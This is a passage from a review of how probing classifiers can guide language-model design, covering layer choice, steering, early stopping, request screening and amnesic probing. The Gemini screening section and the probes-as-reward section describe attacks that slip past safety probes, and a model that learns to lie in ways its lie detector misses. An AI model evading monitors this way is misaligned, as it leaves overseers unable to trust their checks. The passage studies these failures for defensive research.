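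The result relevant to choosing a system concerns the translation units into which it cuts text, which can be whole words, single characters or subwords. One common subword method cuts "shooting" into "sho" and "oting", while another, which looks for meaningful parts, cuts it into "shoot" and "ing". Systems that read characters gave the best vectors for morphology, up to 14% better than systems that read whole words. Subwords gave better vectors for grammatical relations. Belinkov and colleagues therefore considered characters more viable for languages with many word endings, such as Czech, but inferior for pairs whose sentence structure differs a lot, such as German and English.

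They did not test this advice by choosing a system from its probing results and checking the choice, and no one seems to have done so since. Their BLEU scores allow a rough check.

| Translation into English from | Morphology probe, subwords → characters (%) | BLEU, subwords → characters |
|---|---|---|
| German | 78.5 → 80.5 | 35.6 → 34.9 |
| Czech | 78.6 → 88.3 | 28.4 → 29.0 |
| Russian | 80.0 → 88.8 | 22.4 → 21.3 |

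Characters scored highest on the probe in all three languages but improved translation only from Czech. The worse translations from German fit the warning about sentence structure. Russian is harder to explain, because its morphology is also rich and the probe favoured characters by almost as much as in Czech, yet the character system translated worse. The differences in BLEU are small, and a second round of training might change some of them.

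A developer would also have to know which probe to trust. Belinkov and colleagues compared four systems for translating Czech into English: a small and a large one trained only on that pair, and a small and a large one trained on four languages paired with English. The large multilingual system translated best, with a BLEU score of 31.4 against 29.6 to 30.0 for the others. It also came first on the probes for morphology and meaning, but last on the probe for syntax. In another experiment, a system trained to copy Arabic sentences did so almost perfectly, but a morphology probe did worse on its vectors than on those of translation systems.

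A translation system must be trained before it can be probed, and by then measuring its BLEU score takes little extra work. Probing would save effort only if developers could use results from one language to choose which system to train for another. The Czech and Russian results disagree, which makes that doubtful.

### Predicting a fine-tuned score

Researchers often judge a pretrained model by its score on a task after fine-tuning, which means training it further on labelled examples of that task. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) complained that probing findings "appear disjointed from the development of models". They tried to connect the two by using probes to predict the fine-tuned score.

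The study used five pretrained models with 12 layers each: RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. To get more models, the researchers damaged copies of the first four by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text for between 500 and 6,000 steps. They did not do this to XLNet because it already learns from reordered text. This gave 25 models. They fine-tuned each one on six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English tests. They also probed every layer for seven linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb or the number of its subject, which gave 84 probe accuracies per model.

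They then fitted a linear regression for each task. If S⁽ᵏ⁾ is a list of probe accuracies for model k, and A⁽ᵏ⁾ is the model's fine-tuned score, the regression looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σₖ (θ · S⁽ᵏ⁾ − A⁽ᵏ⁾)²

A small error means little if all the models score about the same, because any guess near the average will then be close. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the same regression on random numbers and reported

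reduction = (error with random numbers − error with probes) / error with random numbers

The table gives their results using only three of the 84 accuracies, chosen separately for each task. The error is the typical gap between predicted and actual score, in percentage points.

| Task | What the model decides | Error with three probes | Reduction (%) | GPU time to fine-tune one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
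| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 3.3 | 42 | 16 minutes |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 1.5 | 48 | 17 minutes |
| COLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 0.5 | 76 | 45 minutes |
| SST2 | Is the film review positive? | 0.3 | 73 | 6.5 hours |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 0.2 | 81 | 7 hours |
| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | 1.3 | 77 | 18 hours |

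The reductions of 40 to 80% are less impressive than they sound. The table implies that random numbers predicted QNLI scores to within about one point, so the 25 models must have had similar scores on that task. The probes helped least on RTE, where the random error was nearly six points.

The choice of three probes also makes the result look better. Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 ways to pick three accuracies out of 84 and kept the best for each task. They don't describe a similar search for the random numbers. When they repeated the experiment with 400 labelled examples per class instead of 1,200, the average reduction was about the same, but only two of the 18 selected probes were selected again. Many sets of three apparently predict about equally well, and chance may determine which one scores highest.

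This would make sense if the probes mostly measured how badly the scrambled text had damaged a model, since 20 of the 25 models were damaged copies. Developers choose between undamaged models, which may differ in ways these probes don't detect. All 25 models were also small by later standards. Random numbers are an easy baseline to beat, and a tougher one would have been another signal that takes little compute, such as each model's score on the quickest of the six tasks.

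The method does save computing time. Fine-tuning one model on all six tasks took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, while probing it took 0.7 hours on a graphics processor and 1.3 hours on an ordinary one. Most of the saving comes from the three large tasks. Fine-tuning on the smaller RTE task took 16 minutes, less than the 40 minutes needed to compute the representations for all seven probing tasks. Researchers must also fine-tune a collection of models on the target task to find the regression's weights before it can predict anything. The method therefore saves time only on models evaluated after that, and the fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new task.

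Zhu and colleagues also suggest that developers could probe a model during its training to decide which saved version to continue from. They did not try this, but it is a more promising use because one set of probes would work for many versions of the same model.

### A ranking of 59 models

*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from probes. Waldis and colleagues reviewed 274 probing studies and found the results too scattered for comparing models. The studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but only three of the models had results for more than a fifth of the tasks. *Holmes* gathers 208 English datasets in five groups (morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse) and applies linear probes to the last layer of each model. Waldis and colleagues ran it on 59 models and ranked them by winning rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each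 model won.

No model led in every group, but three things about a model affected its rank:

- **Size.** Within two families of models, Pythia and T5, larger versions did better. The gains were clearest above 0.5 billion parameters for Pythia and 1 billion for T5.
- **Architecture.** Among models of up to 220 million parameters, encoder models such as BERT, which read the text on both sides of a word, had a winning rate of 52%, and decoder-only models had 21%. Even Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did not match BERT, with 110 million, at tagging the parts of speech of common words.
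- **Instruction tuning.** Further training to follow instructions raised the winning rate by 10% for morphology, 5% for syntax and 4% for reasoning on average, and lowered it by 3% for semantics and 1% for discourse. The effect varied a great deal. It was +12% overall for FLAN-UL2 and −4% for one version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

The result about architecture is a reason to consider a small encoder before a decoder hundreds of times its size when the task is to label the words of a text. The probe does the same task as the finished system, so its results should largely carry over. The comparison may still be unfair to decoders, because *Holmes* tests only the last layer, which is often not a decoder's best.

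For other uses, the ranking has to serve as a proxy for some other measure. Waldis and colleagues calculated its rank correlation with OpenLLM, a benchmark that scores models on their written answers. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.78 for the reasoning probes and between 0.55 and 0.65 for the other groups of probes. A developer who cares about written answers could use OpenLLM directly instead of the probes.

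The two kinds of test can also produce nearly unrelated rankings. When Waldis and colleagues compared probing with prompting on the same grammar questions, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.05. Most models scored below chance when prompted, so the researchers regard prompting as an unreliable measure of grammatical knowledge. They are probably right, but a developer whose product works by prompting needs to know how the model responds to prompts, which a probe doesn't measure.

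### Choosing a layer

The evidence that probing helps is stronger for choosing between layers of one model than for choosing between models. Many applications use a model's vectors directly, for instance to group similar documents or sort search results, and engineers usually take them from the last layer by default. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several models on 32 such tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for text vectors. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reported a gain of at least 2% from the best intermediate layer in three smaller experiments of the same kind.

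Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the model's training task. Middle layers seem to discard details of the wording and keep more of what a text is about.

To find the best layer, they scored every layer on the tasks. The last layer was one of the candidates, so the chosen layer could not score worse than it on those tasks, and part of a small gain may be luck. An engineer can guard against this by choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring the gain on another. The search takes little compute, because running the model once produces the vectors of every layer. If the best layer is halfway up, the engineer can also drop the layers above it, as Dalvi and colleagues did with layers that a task did not need.

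This procedure needs labelled examples of the target task, so Skean and colleagues also looked for measurements that could point to a good layer without them. One is curvature. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the vectors of successive tokens at some layer, and vₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ is the step from one to the next, the curvature of a text with L tokens is the average angle between successive steps:

C = 1/(L − 2) · Σₖ arccos( vₖ₊₁ · vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) )

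High curvature means that the vectors change abruptly from token to token. Another measurement, DiME, uses two copies of each text, each with a few characters changed. It checks how much better a layer matches the two copies of one text than texts paired at random. Curvature and DiME both tracked task scores closely across the layers of Pythia-410M, DiME most closely. This evidence comes from one fairly small model, and neither measurement is a probe, since neither involves training a classifier or choosing a property to look for.

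The advice to use a middle layer does not hold for every kind of model, so engineers still have to check their own. Skean and colleagues probed five image transformers for image class, and in four of them accuracy rose up to the last layer. The exception was AIM, whose accuracy peaked in the middle. AIM learns to predict an image patch by patch, as a language model predicts text, and Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of training causes the middle peak.

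One can also use all the layers together. In the translation systems of Belinkov and colleagues, a probe given the joined vectors of all four layers predicted morphology and syntax better than a probe on any single layer. The joined vectors are four times as long, so they take more memory to store and more computation to search.

### How much labelled data a comparison needs

Each probe needs labelled examples, and telling two similar models apart can take a lot of them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, worked out how many. They started from a bound in learning theory on how far a trained classifier's accuracy can be from the best achievable, and required that distance to be at most half the gap between the two probes. Solving for the number of training examples n gives

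n = 8 log(2|F| / δ) / (R₁ − R₂)²

where R₁ and R₂ are the two accuracies, |F| is the number of different probes that the computer can represent, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. Halving the gap between two models quadruples the data needed.

Experiments tested the formula by finding the dataset size at which a statistical test would detect a real difference at least 80% of the time. BERT and a copy damaged by scrambled text differed by about 13 points at detecting swapped words, and roughly 1,000 training and 256 test examples were enough to detect this. BERT and GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, differed by only about three points at predicting tense, and detecting that difference took about 16,000 training and 4,000 test examples. The formula's estimates are conservative: they were much higher, between 158,000 and 4.6 million examples depending on the size of the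 pilot study.

BERT and GloVe are very different models. Two recent models that a developer can't decide between may well be closer on a given property, in which case the probe would need an even larger sample to tell them apart. A direct trial on the target task also needs more examples when the models are closer, but the developer usually needs labels for that task anyway, whereas labels for tense or tree depth are useful only for the probe.

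Running the full *Holmes* benchmark on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about six days on a GPU to compute the representations and two more to train the probes. FlashHolmes, a reduced version by Waldis and colleagues, uses 1/32 of the training examples and about 3% of the computing. They estimate that it usually places a model within one or two ranks of its position on the full benchmark, which is accurate enough to draw up a shortlist but not to choose between closely ranked models.

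## Probes as working parts of training and operation

Most of the probes described so far produced a score that someone then had to work out how to use, and that step often failed. Krishna's team, for example, still had to train a recogniser for each candidate layer to find out where the phone loss worked best. But engineers can also leave a probe attached to the model and use its output, without anyone interpreting the score, to correct the model's activations, cut an answer short, flag a dangerous request or provide a reward in training.

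A probe used in training or operation only has to be right often enough on the inputs it receives, so why it is accurate matters less. Engineers can also measure its contribution by running the same system without it.

### Correcting a model in mid-sentence

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tried this on a recurrent language model that other researchers had trained, studying how it matches English verbs to their subjects. In "the estimate of the economists suggests", the verb must agree with "estimate", but the nearer noun, "economists", is plural and can mislead a model. They counted the model as correct on a sentence if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

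Their probes predicted from the model's activations whether the main verb should be singular or plural. One probe used the second layer's memory cell, the part of the network that carries information along the sentence. Averaged over the words, its accuracy was 91% on sentences the model got right and 65% on those it got wrong. The gap was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared. The model seemed to have recorded the subject's number badly from the start, so the researchers intervened at the subject.

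They paused the model just after the subject and ran four probes, one on the hidden activations and one on the memory cell of each of its two layers. They compared each prediction with the correct answer and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the error:

h ← h − η · ∂E/∂h

Here h is the vector of activations, E is the probe's error, and η is the step size, set to 0.5. Training a network uses the same calculation to change the weights permanently, whereas this correction changes the activations for one sentence. The model then processed the remaining words as usual. Probes at later words were also more accurate after the correction, so its effect lasted.

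On 41 test sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, the correction raised the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4%. On 369 nonsense versions of the same sentences, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 75.6%. These gains are modest, at about three and 18 sentences respectively. The correction made no strong difference to perplexity on a small sample of text, so it did little harm elsewhere.

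The method can't improve a model in ordinary use because it must be given the right answer for every sentence, such as whether the verb should be singular. The experiment is more valuable as a causal test of whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

### Shifting activations towards true answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, removed the need for an answer to each new input. (This is Kenneth Li, not the Belinda Li who probed models of text games.) They worked with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of common misconceptions. On the model LLaMA-7B, they found a gap of about 40 percentage points between how well a probe could recognise true answers from the activations and how well the model produced them. Their method tries to close that gap while the model is writing:

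1. Pair each question with each of its listed true and false answers, run all 5,918 pairs through the model, and save the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. For many heads the probe does no better than chance, but the best one reaches 83.3%.
3. Select the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the main setting.
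4. Whenever the model writes a token, add a fixed vector to the output of each selected head.

With this addition, the computation of the attention heads in layer l becomes

x_(l+1) = x_l + Σ_h Q_h (Att_h(P_h x_l) + α σ_h θ_h)

where x_l is the token's vector entering the layer. P_h maps it into the smaller space in which head h works, Att_h draws in information from other tokens, and Q_h maps the result back. The new term is α σ_h θ_h. The vector θ_h is the direction that separates true from false answers in that head, σ_h is how widely activations vary along it, and α sets the strength of the shift. For heads that were not selected, θ_h is zero.

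The researchers tried two choices for θ_h: the probe's weight vector, and the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. The table gives LLaMA-7B's scores with the best strength for each method. The score multiplies how truthful the answers are by how informative they are, so a model can't do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

| Change to LLaMA-7B | Truthful × informative (%) |
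|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Selected heads, random direction | 31.2 |
| Selected heads, probe's own direction | 34.8 |
| All heads, difference of averages | 35.4 |
| Selected heads, difference of averages | 42.3 |

The probes helped mainly by identifying which heads to shift. Shifting only the selected heads scored 6.9 points higher than shifting all of them. Shifting along the probe's direction scored 7.5 points lower than shifting along the difference of averages, which requires no classifier.

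In the best-known result, the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method takes almost no extra computation because the added vectors are the same for every input, so an engineer can write them into the model's bias terms (constants that each layer adds to its output). The vectors found on TruthfulQA also improved LLaMA-7B's scores on three other sets of questions by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

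The shift improved truthfulness less than prompting did. Li and colleagues compared several methods using the same 5% of the questions. LLaMA-7B reached 36.1% with fine-tuning, 43.5% with the shift, and 49.5% with example questions and answers in the prompt. Combining the shift with prompting gave 51.4%, so the probes added about two points to prompting alone. These were small models from 2023, and prompting has remained hard for this kind of intervention to beat.

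### Prompting against steering

Steering means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The paper tested whether each method could detect a concept in a passage, and whether the method could make the model include the concept in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

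The detection score in the table is AUROC, the chance that a passage containing the concept gets a higher score than one without it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
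| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

*AxBench* found that the linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering a model to produce it. This is probably because training a probe rewards any direction that separates text with the concept from text without it, whether or not moving along that direction makes the model produce the concept. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text steered better than the probe, as it had for Li and colleagues. ReFT-r1, which the *AxBench* team designed, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Its steering came much closer to that of fine-tuning, but was still far behind prompting on the larger model.

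*AxBench* is evidence against using a probe's weights to steer, but it provides less evidence about using probes to find where to intervene. Wu and colleagues added each direction to a token's whole vector at one layer. They did not test inference-time intervention, in which Li and colleagues used probes to choose attention heads and then usually shifted those heads along a direction other than the probe's weights.

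The sparse autoencoders in the table are networks trained without labels to break activations into many features, few of which are active at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underrated them. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, the autoencoders came close to LoRA. That would still be well below prompting's score in the original comparison, and the result does not concern probes.

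### Stopping when the answer is right

A probe's task is easier when its output only has to trigger a decision. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and often keep checking after reaching the right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to recognise when a model could stop.

The researchers split each chain of reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the intermediate answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. The probe used the reasoning model's last-layer vector at the end of each part to predict whether the answer there was correct. It separated right from wrong answers well on maths problems, and a linear probe was often enough. It did noticeably worse on vectors from a similar model that had not learned to reason at length.

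The stopping rule ends the chain of reasoning at the first intermediate answer whose probability of being correct, according to the probe, passes a threshold. This works only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule with the model R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems. Without early stopping, the model got 88.6% of the problems right. With the threshold at 0.9, it did equally well with 19% fewer tokens. At 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% right.

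Using about the same number of tokens, the model got roughly 82.5% of the problems right when it stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers, and 87.4% when it stopped using the probe at a threshold of 0.8. The probe's benefit therefore did not come only from shortening the output.

The test covered only one model and one set of problems, though. The researchers tried different thresholds on the test problems themselves, whereas an engineer would have to choose one beforehand. They also cut off chains that the model had already finished, so a live system would need its own way to detect when the model has given an intermediate answer.

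Calibration is the larger concern. Probes trained on MATH worked almost as well on easier school problems, but on AIME, a harder competition, their calibration error rose from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28, so a predicted probability of 0.9 is no longer reliable. A probe trained on maths also did poorly on logic puzzles. Engineers would probably have to train and check a probe for each kind of problem, even though users do not sort their questions by kind.

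### Screening requests to Gemini

A company can screen for dangerous requests by having a second language model read each one, but if that model is as capable as the first, this could double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations that the first model computes anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They put the cost of these probes at less than one ten-thousandth of a language model's.

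The table compares the probe they selected for further tests with language models prompted to do the same job. The overall error is a weighted average over nine kinds of test data. It counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks because real attacks are rare. The long attacks hide a request in a huge amount of code, and the disguised ones contain a request that another model has worked into a story.

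| Classifier | Overall error (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Disguised attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 6.06 | 20.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 13.42 | 33.87 |
| Selected probe | 2.64 | 3.03 | 42.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 | 55.41 | 41.76 |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18 | 99.13 | 47.56 |

The simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short attack in a long text hardly affects the result. The selected probe scores short stretches separately and takes the highest score. Kramár and colleagues could instead have chosen a probe trained directly on long texts. One such probe had an overall error of 2.38%, but training this way was 22 times more expensive.

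The selected probe did slightly worse than Flash and Pro, but the margins of error were wide, so "comparable" is fairer than the paper's statement in one place that its probes perform better than language models. The best results came from using both, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though here too the margins of error overlap.

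Google has since drawn on the study's findings to put probes of this kind into versions of Gemini that the public uses. This is the clearest case of a probe being used at scale, and it involves no claim about why the model represents attacks as it does. Determined attackers remain a problem, because every method in the study missed some attacks that used publicly known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

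### Probe scores as a training reward

In all these cases the probe acts on a finished model. Engineers can also use its output to train the model further, but this can stop the probe from detecting a fault without removing the fault. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave found that a model trained to avoid setting off a lie detector can become more honest or learn to lie in ways the detector misses. They also examined by hand how their detector scored different answers to one question. The score depended mostly on whether the answer was true, but partly on irrelevant features of the wording, and they could write an answer that exploited these. A model could also find such weaknesses during training.

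Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train a model to make fewer false claims (hallucinations). They work for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their report evaluates the company's own method. Checking the claims in long answers takes a lot of work, because a person or a capable model with web search has to look up each one. They therefore ran these checks once and trained probes to imitate them. The model was Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and the questions covered subjects such as law, biology and history.

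The pipeline has four stages:

1. **Finding claims.** One probe marks the stretches of an answer that make a factual claim. A second estimates the probability that each claim is false. Both learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had web search to check the claims.
2. **Responding.** When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
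3. **Scoring the response.** Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate the probability that the response has dealt with the problem. They also learned from Gemini's judgements.
4. **Updating the model.** Reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, changes the model's weights.

For each response the reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

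The original Gemma model scores the first two factors by reading the response. Because the factors are multiplied, a response that would satisfy the probe but makes no sense receives a low reward. The researchers also steered training towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it and the model might otherwise have learned only to retract.

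After training, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. In this test, the model wrote 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes helped to choose among them. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims initially and 13 from responses that fixed or retracted a claim. The other 35 came from inserting the responses into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

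Much of this reduction doesn't depend on the reward. With the probes attached and its corrections inserted into the text, the untrained model reduced false claims about as much as the trained model did without inserted corrections (31%). Using probes only as monitors was therefore enough to achieve over half of the headline reduction. Training made the model better at handling flagged claims and also reduced false claims in its ordinary answers, for which no probe had rewarded it directly.

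Even the complete system dealt with only about a third of the trained model's hallucinations. The probes caught 56% of them, and the model then corrected 22% of those it was alerted to and properly retracted another 36%.

Prasad and colleagues compared their reward probes with having Gemma grade its own responses from 1 to 10. When each method picked the best of 256 responses, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations contained information that its grades reflected poorly. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check every response. These costs do not show whether a model trained on Gemini's own judgements would have been more accurate.

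To make evasion harder, the researchers ran the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text that the model in training had written. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward by changing how it represents a false claim internally, only by changing what it writes. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes, but Gemini's checks showed that the responses did improve during training. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this might change with more training.

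The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so making fewer claims does not explain its drop in errors. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was two points on a test of general knowledge. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers, it preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also supplied the training labels and measured the fall in hallucinations, so any systematic mistake in its judgements would have passed into the probes and then counted as success. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

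### Whether any of this is model design

Giulianelli and colleagues' correction lasted for one sentence, and early stopping and request screening do not change the model at all. The vectors that Li and colleagues added can become a permanent part of a model, but they adjust a finished model without changing its architecture or training. Orgad and colleagues also distinguish such direct control from architectural design. For design, they hope interpretability will replace some trial and error by linking particular choices of data, architecture or training to their effects on behaviour. None of these probes provided such a link.

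The work at Goodfire is different because it makes the probe's score part of the training objective, which is a design change. The change affects only the last stage of training, after Google had built and pretrained the model. The work easily passes the first two of the four tests, since the probes came before this stage and their scores determined what it rewarded. On the third test, the probes beat Gemma's grading of itself, but only at picking responses, not as a reward in training. The fourth test remains open because the evidence comes from one model of moderate size. Prasad and colleagues want to try the method next on flattery and needlessly long code.

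## Whether a probe shows what the model uses

When engineers change a model because of a probing result, they rely on a chain of claims, and the probe's score is direct evidence for only one of them. The translation decoder is an example. Probes found little morphology in its vectors, so researchers also trained it to predict morphological tags. That made sense only if five things were true:

1. The score reflects the model and not the probe. The decoder's vectors really do hold little morphology.
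2. The model uses the information. The decoder relies on its own record of case and gender when it chooses a word.
3. The model's errors come from lacking the information or misusing it. The decoder gets endings wrong because of this gap and not because, say, the words are rare.
4. Some change can alter that. Training on tags puts morphology into the decoder in a form it can use.
5. The change is worth its cost. The same effort spent on more training text would have gained less.

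With baselines and control tasks, probing alone can support the claim that a probe's score reflects the model. It can also hint at where errors come from. In the study of subject–verb agreement, probes were much less accurate on sentences that the model got wrong, but something else could have made those sentences hard for both the model and the probes. Only training runs can show that a change works and is worth making.

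To learn whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to interfere with the model and see what happens to its output. The results of these experiments conflict, and this is the first point on which people who expect probing to guide design disagree with those who don't.

### Properties that a model records without needing them

A network can record a property that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. They trained one copy of each network on these pairs and another on the same number of pairs with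 mixed tenses, then probed both copies for tense.

For one recurrent network, the tense probe scored 82.8% on the copy trained without variation in tense and 82.9% on the copy trained with it, where guessing would score 50%. If networks recorded only what they needed, the probe should have done worse on the first copy. Scores for probes of whether the subject or the object was singular or plural also differed by less than a point between copies.

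Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy on the same kind of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, its accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense had varied in the training pairs.

An artificial task was designed to rule out hidden uses for the property. The inputs were strings of the letters a and b, and a second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller vectors encoded it less well.

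The control for tense was imperfect, because the rules that sorted the sentences agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time. The networks were also small, and none was a transformer. But one clear case is enough to support the finding, and the artificial task provides one. A high probing score alone therefore doesn't give a designer a reason to strengthen a property. Ravichander and colleagues consider a failed probe more informative than a successful one, since a model can't use information it doesn't contain.

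### Removing a property from BERT

Amnesic probing tests directly whether a model uses a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted properties from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. For part of speech, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict part of speech from the vectors in BERT's last layer.
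2. Delete the directions that the classifier relies on. If w is such a direction, scaled to length 1, each vector h becomes h − (w · h)w, which no longer varies along w. A property with many labels has one direction for each label.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, which usually still hold traces of the property, and delete its directions too. Repeat until a new classifier scores no more than one point above always guessing the most common label.
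4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and count how often it predicts the right word.

The repeated deletion is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Deleting anything from a vector may harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the second, they restored the true label as a short extra vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy then recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

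| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion (%) | Words right after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Kind of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
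| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions. Deleting phrase boundaries did no damage, although probes recovered them with over 80% accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors leaves only 30.

Elazar and colleagues also report a rank correlation of only 0.085 between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. They conclude that high probing accuracy doesn't mean that a later part of the network uses the property. The phrase-boundary result supports this better than the correlation does. Raw accuracy is inflated for a property with one very common label, because a probe can score well by always guessing that label, which gives 86.1% on kinds of name. Ranking the six properties by how far the probe beats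 this baseline gives a correlation of about 0.77 with the loss in word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish whether probe performance tracks importance.

In this test BERT could see the word it had to predict, but it was trained to predict hidden words. With the word hidden, BERT predicted about 57% of words correctly. Deleting information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random deletion. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries slightly in the task it was trained for and not at all when the word is visible.

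The pattern of errors also suggests that BERT uses part of speech. Deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech types cut its accuracy at predicting hidden determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. After the deletion, BERT predicted words like "rotate" and "say" where it had predicted "and" or "of".

Probes and deletion also pointed to different layers. When the word was visible, probes recovered its part of speech easily from every layer, but deleting that information did the most harm in layer 11 of 12. Tenney's probing, one of the findings behind DeFormer, had placed part of speech in the early layers, although in a larger BERT. The mismatch undermines the general habit of assuming that a model uses a property in the layer where a probe recovers it best, but not DeFormer itself, whose designers also relied on a separate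 measurement.

Belinkov contrasts these results with the correction of subject–verb agreement, which improved the model's answers. Both findings can be right because they concern different properties in different models. Probes sometimes find information that a model uses, but we can't tell when from the score alone.

### Whether deletion removes only the property

These conclusions assume that the procedure deletes the property and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) question this assumption in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They built a set-up as favourable as possible to a probe learning only the target concept's features, but the trained probe still put some weight on other features. Deleting a probe's direction therefore also deletes part of those other features, and INLP repeats the deletion hundreds of times.

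Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection trains no classifier. For each label i it computes

wᵢ = uᵢ − uᵣ

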